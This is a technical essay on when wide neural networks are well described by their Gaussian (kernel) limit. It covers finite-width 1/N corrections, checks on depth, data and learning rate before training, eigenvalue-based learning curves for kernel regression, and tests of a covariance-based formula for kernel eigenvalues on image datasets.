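### The general recursion and the physics vocabulary

For other activation functions, the recursion for one input is, to leading order in $1/N$,

$$V^{\ell+1}=\frac{c^2}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma(u)^2\big]+\Big(c\,\frac{d}{dK}\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)^2\big]\Big)^2V^{\ell},$$

where $u$ is a Gaussian with variance $K=K^\ell$. The term with $1/N$ is fresh sampling noise, from averaging over $N$ neurons instead of infinitely many. The term with $V^\ell$ carries forward the variation that lower layers have already produced, multiplied by the square of a slope. In the linear network the slope equals $c$. With $c$ above 1, both the kernel and its variation grow exponentially with depth, and with $c$ below 1 the signal fades away. At $c=1$ the kernel keeps its size and $V$ grows only in proportion to depth. Roberts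 and colleagues call such settings of the weight variance critical, and they find growth proportional to depth very generally at criticality.

This calculation resembles a renormalisation flow in physics, which averages over small-scale details in steps and tracks how the few numbers that describe the remaining system change from one scale to the next. Yaida works through layers instead of scales, averaging over the neurons and weights of one layer at a time, starting from the input, and tracking the kernel, its $1/N$ correction and the fourth cumulant. The remaining cumulants are of order $1/N^2$ or smaller, so they do not contribute to the first correction.

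The essay *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes infinite width as a generically unstable fixed point of this flow. A fixed point is a state that a step of the flow leaves unchanged. Here the fixed point is a Gaussian distribution with $V=0$, and at any finite width each additional layer moves the network away from it.

The literature uses several other terms from field theory, and each has a plain statistical meaning.

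| Term in field theory | Meaning for a random network |
|---|---|
| Free theory | The Gaussian limit |
| Connected correlator | Joint cumulant |
| Action | Minus the logarithm of the probability density, up to a constant |
| Quartic coupling | The size of the fourth-order term in the action, zero for a Gaussian |
| Interaction | Dependence between neurons of the same layer |
| Running coupling | A coefficient in the action that changes from layer to layer |

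### Cumulants of networks, not of data

These cumulants, like the Gaussian limit, describe random weights, not data. For a single MNIST image, a nonzero $V$ means that different random networks respond to the image with different overall strength. It does not measure dependence among the pixels. In the deep linear network, $V$ depends on the image only through its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), so scrambling the pixels would not change $V$.

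With several inputs, the fourth cumulant can involve four of them at once. If the network is fully connected and has Gaussian first-layer weights, the cumulant still depends on the inputs only through their pairwise dot products. This is because the dot products determine the inputs up to a rotation or reflection, and applying either to all the inputs together does not change the distribution of the first layer's preactivations.

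Ordinary gradient descent respects the same symmetry, so at any width, the distribution of a trained network's predictions over random initializations depends on the inputs only through dot products, including those with the test input. If "correlational" means depending only on pairwise similarities, then even a narrow fully connected network that learns features is correlational, and the definition doesn't distinguish it from a network in the Gaussian limit. The useful distinction is whether the labels can change which inputs the network treats as similar.

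### What the first correction does to learning

In the Gaussian limit, doubling every label doubles the mean prediction. This is no longer true at finite width, as we can see with just one training example.

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ ReLU neurons, $c=2$ and an input of length 1, so that $K=1$. Suppose that we observe a single label $y$ at this input with noise of variance 1, and that the network learns by Bayesian inference. For a known hidden layer the best estimate of the noiseless output is $yG/(G+1)$, which is $y/2$ if $G=1$. But $G$ varies between hidden layers, and a large label is more probable under those with large $G$. Observing a large label therefore shifts belief towards such layers, and the estimate shrinks less towards zero. To first order in $1/N$ the mean prediction is

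$$\frac y2+\frac5N\Big(\frac{y^3}{32}-\frac{3y}{16}\Big).$$

At width 100, labels of 1, 2 and 4 give predictions of 0.492, 0.994 and 2.063. Quadrupling the smallest prediction would give only 1.969. A slightly different fixed kernel would also produce the term proportional to $y$ inside the bracket, but no fixed kernel can produce the cubic term.

Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, find the same structure with many examples. In their calculation, the parts of the $1/N$ correction that are linear in the labels redefine the kernel in a way that does not depend on the task. They regard the cubic part as an initial form of feature learning.

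Under gradient descent the departure from linearity comes from movement of the neural tangent kernel. A linear network with one hidden layer and a single scalar input $x=1$ has output $f=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_iW_i$ and tangent kernel $\Theta=\frac1N\sum_i(a_i^2+W_i^2)$. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\Theta\,(f-y),\qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt}=-\frac4N f\,(f-y).$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives an exact relation between the kernel and the output at every moment of training:

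$$\Theta^2=\Theta_0^2+\frac4N\big(f^2-f_0^2\big).$$

The kernel starts near 2 and grows by about $y^2/N$ as the output goes from 0 to $y$. With width $N = 1{,}000$ and a label of 1, it grows from 2 to about 2.001. Individual weights change by much more, of order $1/\sqrt N$, but most of their effects on the kernel cancel.

The change in the kernel is quadratic in the label. With more inputs, each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights computed from the kernel, so a quadratic change in the kernel adds a cubic term to the prediction. This is the gradient-descent counterpart of the Bayesian example.

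To follow training at order $1/N$, Roberts and colleagues need the first, second and third derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. At this order, the trained network also depends on details of the learning algorithm that make no difference in their infinite-width description.

### The second condition: few examples

In the example with one label, the label carried a little information about $G$. With $P$ labels, the effects can accumulate because each label carries information about the same shared quantities. Before training, $G$ has a variance of order $1/N$, so $P$ labels can shift it by an amount of order $P/N$. This is the reason for the assumption about datapoints that Vaintrob mentioned in his reply. With only a few examples, the second condition holds automatically, and the layer-by-layer recursions are enough.

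Roberts and colleagues argued in 2021 that most networks in practical use have a small $L/N$, so the theory truncated at order $1/N$ should describe them with "great quantitative correspondence". This argument is sound for random networks evaluated on a few inputs, but not for networks trained on large datasets, because $L/N$ does not depend on the training set size $P$. Ringel and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian limit is "an uncontrolled approximation for most realistic scenarios". Every term of the $1/N$ series contains sums over the training set, so they expect the series to converge poorly unless $P\ll N$. They put typical widths at about 1,000 neurons for fully connected networks and 100 channels for convolutional ones.

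We can see how fast the trouble grows from their formula for a network with one hidden layer. The cubic correction contains the factor $P^2/N$ multiplied by three copies of the error that the Gaussian limit leaves. This error shrinks with more data, which helps. If the squared error falls as $P^{-\alpha}$, the correction scales as

$$\frac{P^{\,2-3\alpha/2}}{N}.$$

At fixed width, adding data makes the correction smaller only if $\alpha>4/3$. Ringel and colleagues compare this threshold with exponents that Bahri and others published in 2024, which were about 1 in some settings and between 0.26 and 0.58 in others. These are all below the threshold, so the correction grows with data, as $\sqrt P/N$ for $\alpha=1$ and as $P^{1.25}/N$ for $\alpha=0.5$.

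Making the network bigger along with the dataset does not necessarily make the correction smaller. The number of parameters in a deep network is roughly proportional to $N^2$, so if it grows in proportion to $P$, $N$ grows as $\sqrt P$. The correction then stays constant if $\alpha=1$ and grows if $\alpha$ is smaller.

Estimating the correction from the raw count $P$ can make it seem too large when the data are highly structured. For linear networks trained on Gaussian data with $d$ equally important directions, Ringel and colleagues find that the relative correction is of order $d/N$ once $P$ is comparable with $d$, and that it does not grow with more data. If the importance of the directions instead falls off as a power law, the correction grows without limit, but more slowly than $P$. In the Gaussian case, a width of $N=1{,}000$ and $d=784$, the number of input coordinates in MNIST, would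 give $d/N=0.78$, which is too large to trust a first-order correction.

Even so, first-order theory has been surprisingly useful outside the range where it is valid. Rescaling the output, noise and weight decay to keep the first correction constant as the width grows gives rules for transferring settings from small networks to large ones. Practitioners have had some success with these rules where $P$ far exceeds $N$. Ringel and colleagues say nobody has yet explained why they work there.

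### When examples and neurons are comparable in number

If $P$ and $N$ grow together, stopping at the first correction is no longer justified. For networks that learn by Bayesian inference, there is a simple alternative to computing more terms. In the simplest version, the network still predicts with a Gaussian process, but the labels determine the overall size of the kernel. Li and Sompolinsky introduced this approach for deep linear networks in 2021, and Pacelli and others extended it to nonlinear networks in 2023.

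A linear network with one hidden layer shows why. Its output is $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_i\sum_jW_{ij}x_j$. If we hold the output weights $a_i$ fixed, $f$ is a weighted sum of the Gaussian $W_{ij}$, so it is exactly a Gaussian process with kernel $g\,x\cdot x'$, where $g=\frac1N\sum_i a_i^2$. The random network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes that differ only in $g$, which starts out close to 1.

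Training changes how probable each value of $g$ is. With noiseless labels, at most as many examples as input dimensions, and $N$ and $P$ both large, the most probable value solves

$$g^2-\Big(1-\frac PN\Big)g-\frac{Y}{N}=0,\qquad Y=y^{\top}K^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ is the matrix of dot products among the training inputs. The random starting distribution favours $g=1$ and the labels favour $g=Y/P$. The solution lies between the two.

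With half as many examples as neurons, if the labels are the size that random networks typically produce, then $Y=P$ and $g$ stays at 1. If the labels are ten times larger, then $Y=100P$ and $g$ rises to 7.3, although fitting the labels alone would give $g=100$.

For noiseless labels, the factor $g$ changes the spread of the predictions but not their mean. The regression formula for the mean multiplies by the kernel once and by its inverse once, so $g$ cancels. With noisy labels, multiplying the kernel by $g$ has the same effect on the mean as dividing the assumed noise variance by $g$, so the network has in effect tuned one smoothing parameter to the data.

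For nonlinear networks, deriving the rescaled kernel requires an approximation. Ringel and colleagues assume that, for each hidden neuron, a certain sum over the data is Gaussian over the neuron's random input weights. They tested the resulting theory on linear networks with 50 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on a linear target. Its predictions closely matched averages over about 30 trained networks at each setting. They also cite Baglioni and others, who in 2024 reported accurate predictions for nonlinear networks on real datasets.

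The usual measure of how much this kernel adjustment helps a network learn is sample complexity, the rate at which the number of examples needed to learn a target grows with the input dimension $d$. Ringel and colleagues conclude that the rescaled-kernel regime includes notable feature-learning effects but remains in the same sample-complexity class as Gaussian process regression. Multiplying a kernel by a constant strengthens every pattern it can represent by the same factor, so the patterns that matter to the task gain no strength relative to the others. If the Gaussian process needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn a quadratic target, so does the network with the rescaled kernel.

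A network that departs measurably from the Gaussian limit may only have changed the size of its kernel, so the departure does not show that the network has learned structure that a fixed kernel would miss.

The approximation itself fails when a network has learned the linear part of its target and mainly nonlinear parts remain. The contributions from different inputs to each neuron's sum are then no longer weakly correlated, so the sum stops being Gaussian. Under mean-field scaling, networks can learn quadratic and cubic parts of some targets from a number of examples proportional to $d$. Describing this requires a theory in which the kernel's shape, not only its size, adapts to the labels.

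### A checklist before training

We can check whether a Gaussian description is plausible from a network's specification, its dataset and one calculation at the random start.

| Quantity | Gaussian description plausible if | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| $L/N$ | $5L/N$ is well below 1 (ReLU) | Random starting networks differ widely from one another |
| $P/N$ | Well below 1 | Corrections accumulate over the examples |
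| Output scaling | The output is $\sqrt N$ times an average over neurons, and labels are no larger than typical starting outputs | The kernel can change even in a very wide network |
| Step size times the largest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix | Below 2 | Training diverges, or the kernel shrinks abruptly |

The number 5 is specific to plain ReLU networks with the critical weight variance. Roberts and colleagues report that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let a network be deeper at the same width before the expansion fails.

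**Output scaling** is easy to overlook because a single multiplier in the code can switch a network from standard to mean-field scaling. Large labels have a similar effect. In the linear example with a rescaled kernel, labels ten times their typical size would raise $g$ from 1 to 1.6 even when $P$ is only 1% of $N$.

**Learning rate.** Under gradient flow, the learning rate only sets the unit of time. Ringel and colleagues note, citing work from 2020 by Lewkowycz and others, that it can have qualitative effects when the steps are finite. The scalar linear network from the previous example makes one such effect visible. With a target of 0 and step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent gives exactly

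$$f\to\Big(1-\eta\Theta+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{N}\Big)f,\qquad \Theta\to\Theta-\frac{\eta f^2}{N}\,(4-\eta\Theta).$$

If a network of width 1,000 starts with kernel $\Theta=2$ and output $f=1$, one training step with learning rate $\eta=0.5$ brings the output almost to zero and changes the kernel by less than 0.1%.

With $\eta=1.5$, the product $\eta\Theta$ starts at 3, and the output overshoots zero by more each time: 1, $-2$, 4, $-8$, 14, $-19$. By then $f^2/N$ is no longer small, and the kernel falls rapidly. Once $\eta\Theta$ is below 2, the output settles towards zero, but the kernel ends near 0.12, about a sixteenth of its initial value.

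This is the catapult effect. Widening the network does not prevent it, because the output only needs a few more steps to grow to order $\sqrt N$. In this model the effect occurs when $\eta\Theta$ is between 2 and 4, and training diverges when $\eta\Theta$ is well above 4.

If a network fails one of these checks, the expansion is no longer guaranteed to be accurate, but the network has not necessarily learned features. Only measurements on the trained network can show how far its kernel moved. The checks are most useful for preventing the common mistake of inferring from a small $L/N$ that the trained network must be nearly Gaussian.

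A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons has $L/N=0.001$, so before training it is very close to Gaussian. If it is trained on 100 MNIST images, $P/N=0.1$, so the first correction is a reasonable place to start. With the full training set of 60,000 images, $P/N$ is 60.

The two ratios are much further apart for a large language model. A model with, in round numbers, 60 layers, a width of 7,000 and 15 trillion training tokens (words and word fragments) has a depth-to-width ratio below 0.01, but about two billion tokens per unit of width.

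The token count is only a rough stand-in for $P$. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and large collections contain many near-repetitions, so there are fewer independent examples than tokens. The theory also assumes that the network trains to convergence on a fixed dataset, whereas a language model may see most of its text only once. But even if only one token in a million counted as an independent example, $P/N$ would still be around 2,000.

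It is just as unclear what to count as the width. The Gaussian limit for networks with attention also requires the number of attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, to go to infinity. With 100 heads per layer, the ratio of depth to heads would be 0.6 rather than 0.01. Yaida keeps the number of outputs fixed as the width grows, while a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands or more.

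## What a fixed kernel learns from data

A fixed kernel can learn strongly nonlinear relations between inputs and labels, but some relations require far more examples than others. We can use the kernel and the distribution of the inputs to estimate how many examples each one requires. For some image datasets, the covariance matrix of the pixels is nearly all we need to know about that distribution.

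### What the regression formula uses

In the regression formula, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights depend on the inputs only through their pairwise similarities. This remains true if we add a constant $\delta\ge0$, called the ridge, to the diagonal of the similarity matrix. So if we write each label as a sum of two parts, train on each part separately and add the two predictions, we get the prediction for the original labels. This lets us break a complicated target into pieces and work out how well kernel regression learns each one.

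Pairwise similarities between examples can carry much more than pairwise correlations between pixels. For inputs of length 1 with dot product $s=x\cdot x'$, the NTK of the ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has the power series

$$\Theta^1=0.318+s+0.477\,s^2+0.066\,s^4+\dots$$

The squared term is itself a dot product, between two much longer lists:

$$(x\cdot x')^2=\sum_{j,k}(x_jx_k)\,(x'_jx'_k).$$

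Each list contains the products of all pairs of coordinates, and the term in $s^4$ compares products of four coordinates. Regression with this kernel therefore fits a weighted sum of such products without listing them. A kernel of this kind can fit the relation $Y=X^2$, which covariance does not detect.

### Eigenvalues and eigenfunctions

The most convenient pieces of a target are the kernel's eigenfunctions. A function $e_i$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ if

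$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[k(x,x')\,e_i(x')\big]=\lambda_i\,e_i(x),$$

where $x'$ is a random input from the data distribution. The left side replaces the function's value at $x$ by an average of its values everywhere, weighted by similarity to $x$. An eigenfunction keeps its shape under this smoothing and only changes in size. Functions that vary slowly between similar inputs tend to have large eigenvalues. If a function keeps changing sign between similar inputs, the average nearly cancels and the eigenvalue is small.

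Suppose the data consist of the two training inputs from the earlier ReLU example, equally likely. The eigenfunctions of the NTK are then the constant function, with eigenvalue 1.47, and the function that equals $+1$ on one input and $-1$ on the other, with eigenvalue 0.53. These eigenvalues are half those of the NTK matrix, because the definition averages over the two inputs instead of adding them.

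We can scale the eigenfunctions so that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. The kernel and the target function then become sums:

$$k(x,x')=\sum_i\lambda_i\,e_i(x)\,e_i(x'),\qquad f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,e_i(x).$$

Kernel regression is linear regression on the features $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,e_i(x)$, with the same penalty on every weight. Producing $e_i$ from its feature requires a weight of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues are penalized more and are harder to learn. The eigenfunctions depend on the data distribution as well as the kernel, so a function can be easy for a network to learn on one dataset and hard for the same network on another.

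### Learning curves

A learning curve gives the test error as a function of the sample count $P$. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived one for each eigenfunction separately. They used two approximate methods, which gave the same answer. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a shorter derivation and a form that is easier to use. It starts with a threshold $\rho$, the positive solution of

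$$P=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\rho}+\frac{\delta}{\rho}.$$

More examples mean a lower threshold. The learnability of $e_i$ is then

$$q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\rho},$$

which is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above the threshold and close to 0 for those far below. Averaged over training sets, the learned function contains $q_iv_i$ of the eigenfunction $e_i$, where the target contains $v_i$. If the labels have noise of variance $s^2$, the expected squared error on a new noisy label is

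$$\frac{P}{P-\sum_iq_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-q_i)^2v_i^2+s^2\Big).$$

The factor in front is greater than 1 and accounts for overfitting to the particular training set.

As $P$ grows, the threshold falls below successively smaller eigenvalues, so regression learns the components with large eigenvalues first. Simon and colleagues find that one more training example increases $q_i$ in proportion to $q_i(1-q_i)$, so it helps most with components that are about half learned.

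These curves are approximate, but Simon and colleagues prove an exact law that constrains them. The learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to $P$ when the ridge $\delta$ is zero, and to less than $P$ when it is positive. The total is therefore at most one unit per example, divided among the eigenfunctions. Raising one eigenvalue can only reduce the learnability of the other eigenfunctions.

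In the Gaussian limit, gradient descent also learns eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues first, because it removes the error along each eigenfunction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Stopping early has nearly the same effect as a larger ridge. Simon and colleagues use this to explain why, as Nakkiran and others observed in 2020, a network's test error early in training hardly depends on the size of its training set. At that stage, training time sets the threshold, and extra examples can't lower it until training continues longer.

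### Degree and sample count

Suppose the inputs have no preferred direction, for instance because they are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The kernel of a fully connected network then depends only on the dot product of the two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are polynomials with their lower-degree parts removed, and all those of degree $m$ share one eigenvalue. There are about $d^m/m!$ independent polynomials of degree $m$. The sum of their eigenvalues hardly changes with $d$, so each eigenvalue is of order $d^{-m}$. The threshold reaches that level after roughly $d^m$ examples.

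Bordelon and colleagues find that, in the limit of large $d$, regression learns in distinct stages. When $P$ is a large multiple of $d^m$, it has learned all degrees below $m$ and nothing of the degrees above $m$. The error at degree $m$ falls as the inverse square of that multiple. This rule relies on the same approximations as the learning curves and is not a theorem.

We can see the stages in a simple case with $d=100$. Let the eigenvalues of the linear functions add up to 1, those of the quadratic functions add up to 1, and those of all higher degrees together also add up to 1. (We leave out the constant function.) Each of the 100 linear functions then has eigenvalue 0.01, and each of about 5,000 quadratic functions has eigenvalue 0.0002. The higher-degree eigenvalues are so small that together they act like a ridge of 1, as long as $P$ is not much above 10,000. The equation for the threshold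 becomes

$$P=\frac{1}{0.01+\rho}+\frac{1}{0.0002+\rho}+\frac1\rho .$$

For noiseless targets with mean square 1, it gives:

| $P$ | $\rho$ | Learnability, linear | Error, linear target | Learnability, quadratic | Error, quadratic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.0021 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

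With 100 examples, the error on a quadratic target is above 1, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. Simon and colleagues show that this happens for any eigenfunction with a small enough eigenvalue, because regression fits the examples with functions that are easier to learn. With 1,000 examples, 480 of the 1,000 units of learnability go to polynomials of degree three and above, but there are so many of these polynomials that regression learns practically nothing about any of them.

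Trained networks showed the same stages in experiments by Bordelon and colleagues in 2020. A four-layer network with 500 neurons per hidden layer began to learn quadratic targets only after about 200 examples, and it did not learn degree-four targets at all in the range they tested. The infinite-width theory matched these results closely. In 2021, Simon and colleagues found good agreement for networks of width 500, and in one experiment even at width 20.

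Real images have preferred directions, which let a fixed kernel learn some polynomials from far fewer examples than it would otherwise need. If MNIST images had no preferred directions, their 784 pixels would give about 307,000 independent quadratic functions, five times the number of training images, and a fixed kernel could learn little beyond linear functions.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid this rapid growth with dimension if the target is local, meaning it depends on small neighbourhoods of the input.

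### When a few directions dominate

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal directions of the data, and its eigenvalues $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along them. For photographs, the first few directions typically describe broad patterns of light and dark and account for much of the variance. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula that turns these variances into kernel eigenvalues. The formula applies to rotation-invariant kernels, whose value stays the same if we rotate both inputs together. These include the NNGP kernel and the NTK of fully connected networks.

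First, write the kernel as a power series in the dot product, for inputs of typical length:

$$k(x,x')=\sum_{m\ge0}\frac{c_m}{m!}(x\cdot x')^m .$$

Then let $z_i$ be the coordinate of the input along principal direction $i$, rescaled to variance 1. For a polynomial of degree $\alpha_1$ in $z_1$, $\alpha_2$ in $z_2$ and so on, with total degree $m$, the proposed eigenvalue is

$$\lambda=c_m\,\gamma_1^{\alpha_1}\gamma_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots$$

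The corresponding eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials, one for each direction. The first few are $z$, $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$. They are powers of $z$ with the lower-degree parts subtracted, so that different ones are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. Karkada and colleagues call their proposal the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution.)

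We can derive the formula informally in one dimension for the kernel $\exp(xx')$, where every $c_m$ equals 1. Expanding the exponential as a power series gives the features $1, x, x^2/\sqrt2, x^3/\sqrt6, \ldots$. Let $x$ be Gaussian with a small variance $\gamma$, so that each feature is typically much smaller than the one before. The constant has eigenvalue 1, and $x$ has eigenvalue $\gamma$. The quadratic feature overlaps with the constant, and subtracting the overlap leaves $(x^2-\gamma)/\sqrt2$, which has mean square $\gamma^2$. Similarly, subtracting the cubic feature's overlap with $x$ leaves a remainder with mean square $\gamma^3$.

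Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limits. In the first, the width $\sigma$ of the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, goes to infinity. In the second, the coefficients $c_m$ of a dot-product kernel shrink from each degree to the next by a factor that goes to zero. Both limits make the kernel vary slowly over the spread of the data. The theorems don't cover the kernels of ReLU networks, because the coefficients of those kernels eventually grow faster than exponentially. Their series is useful only if we stop at a moderate degree, usually between five and ten. The formula is therefore a hypothesis to test for ReLU networks and for real images.

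### A cubic before a linear term

Take the kernel $\exp(x\cdot x')$ and Gaussian inputs with variances 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02 along three principal directions. By the formula, each eigenvalue is just a product of variances. This kernel also has an exact solution for Gaussian data. Along a direction with variance $\gamma$, each extra degree multiplies the eigenvalue by

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-4\gamma^2}}{2\gamma}$$

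instead of $\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.3$ this factor is $1/3$. All the exact eigenvalues below also contain a common factor of 1.06.

| Function | Formula | Exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in direction 1 | 0.300 | 0.353 |
| Linear in direction 2 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Quadratic in direction 1 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| Product of directions 1 and 2 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Cubic in direction 1 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
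| Linear in direction 3 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Kernel regression learns the cubic in direction 1 before the linear term in direction 3. When the threshold has dropped to 0.03, for example, the exact eigenvalues give a learnability of 0.57 for the cubic and 0.41 for the linear term. So "correlational" cannot mean "linear" here. Kernel regression learns a high-degree relation early if it involves only high-variance directions, and learns even a linear relation late if it involves a direction that barely varies.

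In the table, the formula ranks the linear term in direction 2 above the quadratic term in direction 1, but the exact solution reverses their order. The approximation requires the largest variance to be well below $c_m/c_{m+1}$, which is 1 for this kernel. If any direction had a variance of 0.5 or more, the average of $k(x,x)$ would be infinite, and the formula would give plausible but meaningless numbers.

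### Tests on images

Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on three image datasets. CIFAR-5m contains more than five million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. ImageNet-32 contains photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those of a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, a Laplace kernel ($\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert/\sigma)$) on SVHN and a ReLU NTK on ImageNet-32. Before testing the Laplace kernel and the NTK, however, they made the variances of the principal directions more equal and rescaled every image vector to the same length.

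They then put the predicted eigenvalues into the learning-curve equations, which gave accurate curves for artificial polynomial targets and for real labels, such as whether a house number was even or odd. The method also predicted roughly how many examples regression needs to learn particular polynomials of ImageNet images, not only how that number scales. When they instead modelled the data as a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the predictions were clearly wrong.

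The "only raw data statistics" in the title include a great deal of information about the labels. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled images and up to 30,000 polynomials to find how much of each polynomial the target contains. The coefficient of a cubic polynomial involves the average of the label multiplied by three input coordinates, which is a fourth-order statistic. They also had to remove overlaps between the polynomials on the actual images, since these would vanish only for exactly Gaussian data. The results therefore support a limited version of the input-covariance reading. For these datasets, the covariance matrix largely determines which functions of an image are easy to learn, but not which of those functions the labels follow.

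Even this limited version does not hold in general. Suppose $x$ is $0.3$ or $-0.3$ with equal probability. The kernel $\exp(xx')$ then has only two eigenvalues, 1.004 for the constant function and 0.090 for the linear function, because $x^2$ is constant. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance also has a quadratic eigenfunction, with eigenvalue 0.008, and infinitely many eigenfunctions of higher degree.

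Karkada and colleagues identify three causes of failure:

- **A kernel that varies too quickly.** On synthetic Gaussian data whose largest variance was 0.83, the formula broke down once the width of the Gaussian kernel fell to about 1.
- **Too few important directions.** The effective dimension, $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$, measures how many directions share the variance. If it is low, the lengths of the inputs vary widely, whereas the power series is correct only at one length. An effective dimension of about 20 is usually enough for the Laplace kernel, and the ReLU NTK is particularly sensitive to low values. CIFAR-5m has about 9 before any preprocessing. The Gaussian kernel is smooth enough not to need this condition.
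- **Data that are too far from Gaussian.** With the same Gaussian kernel, the formula worked best on CIFAR-10, less well on SVHN, worse on MNIST and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics.

The poor result on MNIST bears on Vaintrob's remark that it is an accident that Gaussian methods can learn this dataset. Fixed kernels do learn MNIST, but a Gaussian model of the pixels describes their learning less accurately than it does for the more complicated CIFAR-10 photographs. MNIST must therefore be easy for kernels for some reason other than its images being unusually close to Gaussian.

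### The same order in networks that learn features

The formula is also informative about networks outside the Gaussian limit. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, scaled so that the hidden layers change during training even at large width. They trained each network to fit a single Hermite polynomial, using new examples at every step. To check that the networks were learning features, they examined the first layer's weights in a smaller experiment and found that, after training, the weights were concentrated on the input coordinates that the target used.

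Networks took longer to learn polynomials with smaller predicted eigenvalues $\lambda$, both on Gaussian data and on CIFAR-5m. The training time to reach an error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. When Karkada and colleagues rescaled the output to make training lazy, the time became proportional to $\lambda^{-1}$, as the fixed-kernel theory predicts. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as long to learn in a network that learns features, and about 100 times as long in a lazy one.

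So we can't infer that a network's kernel stayed fixed from the order in which it learns simple and complicated functions. The spacing of the learning times is more informative. But because each network learned only one polynomial, the experiment couldn't test whether learning one part of a target helps a network find another. It also had an unlimited supply of examples, so it measured training time, not how many examples a network needs when it reuses a fixed dataset.

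### Gaussian data and Gaussian features

The predictions on images rely on two separate Gaussian approximations. Karkada and colleagues model the pixels as Gaussian to obtain the eigenvalues. The learning-curve equations assume Gaussian universality, which means that replacing the eigenfunction values $e_1(x),e_2(x),\dots$ with independent Gaussian variables that have the same second-order statistics does not change the test error.

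Gaussian pixels do not produce Gaussian features. If $z$ is Gaussian, the features $z$ and $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ are uncorrelated but dependent, and the second is not Gaussian because it never falls below $-0.71$. Universality concerns the test error, which combines the effects of many features, and it can be a good approximation even though individual features are neither Gaussian nor independent. According to Karkada and colleagues, the equations become exact only in an idealised limit in which the sample count and the number of eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues grow together. In experiments, they are accurate even for modest sample counts.

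MNIST shows that the two approximations can come apart. Bordelon and colleagues computed the eigenfunctions numerically from 8,000 MNIST images, without assuming that the pixels were Gaussian. The learning curve that they predicted agreed closely with kernel regression and with a trained network. Universality of the features was therefore a good approximation on a dataset where the Gaussian model of the pixels is poor. (A separate line of work, including a 2020 paper by Goldt and others, argues that networks often learn complicated data much as they would learn Gaussian data with the same covariance.)

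Universality breaks down when each example carries information about only a few features. Suppose each input has a single nonzero coordinate, in a random position, with value $\sqrt d$ or $-\sqrt d$. The coordinates then have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlations, as $d$ independent standard Gaussians would. Let the target be a noiseless weighted sum of the coordinates, and use the plain dot-product kernel with a negligible ridge. Regression learns nothing about a coordinate's weight until a training example has a nonzero value there, and then it learns the weight perfectly.

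After $d$ examples, about 37% of the coordinates have never appeared, so the same fraction of the initial error remains. With Gaussian inputs, $d$ examples would determine all $d$ weights and the error would be zero, as the learning-curve equations predict. So even for linear regression, the population covariances do not determine the learning curve, because sample covariances can deviate from them in different ways. Data with many rare features, such as text with many rare words, could cause similar prediction errors.

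### Enough data for any function

Many kernels are universal, meaning they can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. This seems to imply that a fixed kernel can learn any regularity given enough examples, which is an objection to any claim that fixed kernels miss some of them.

Not every kernel is universal. The power series for the kernel of a ReLU network without biases contains no odd powers above the first. On inputs of length 1, the kernel's cubic eigenfunctions therefore have eigenvalue zero, so it cannot learn them from any amount of data. Adding biases restores the missing powers.

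The objection is correct for universal kernels, but it concerns unlimited data. With $P$ examples, the conservation law of Simon and colleagues limits a kernel's total learnability over any complete set of orthogonal functions to at most $P$. They also show that the error on a target with mean square 1 is at least $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the target's learnability, so a small error requires a learnability close to 1. A fixed kernel can therefore learn at most about 60,000 orthogonal functions well from 60,000 examples, and a different kernel would only change which ones. This limit does not apply to a network that changes its kernel in response to the labels, because it can in effect use a different kernel for each target.

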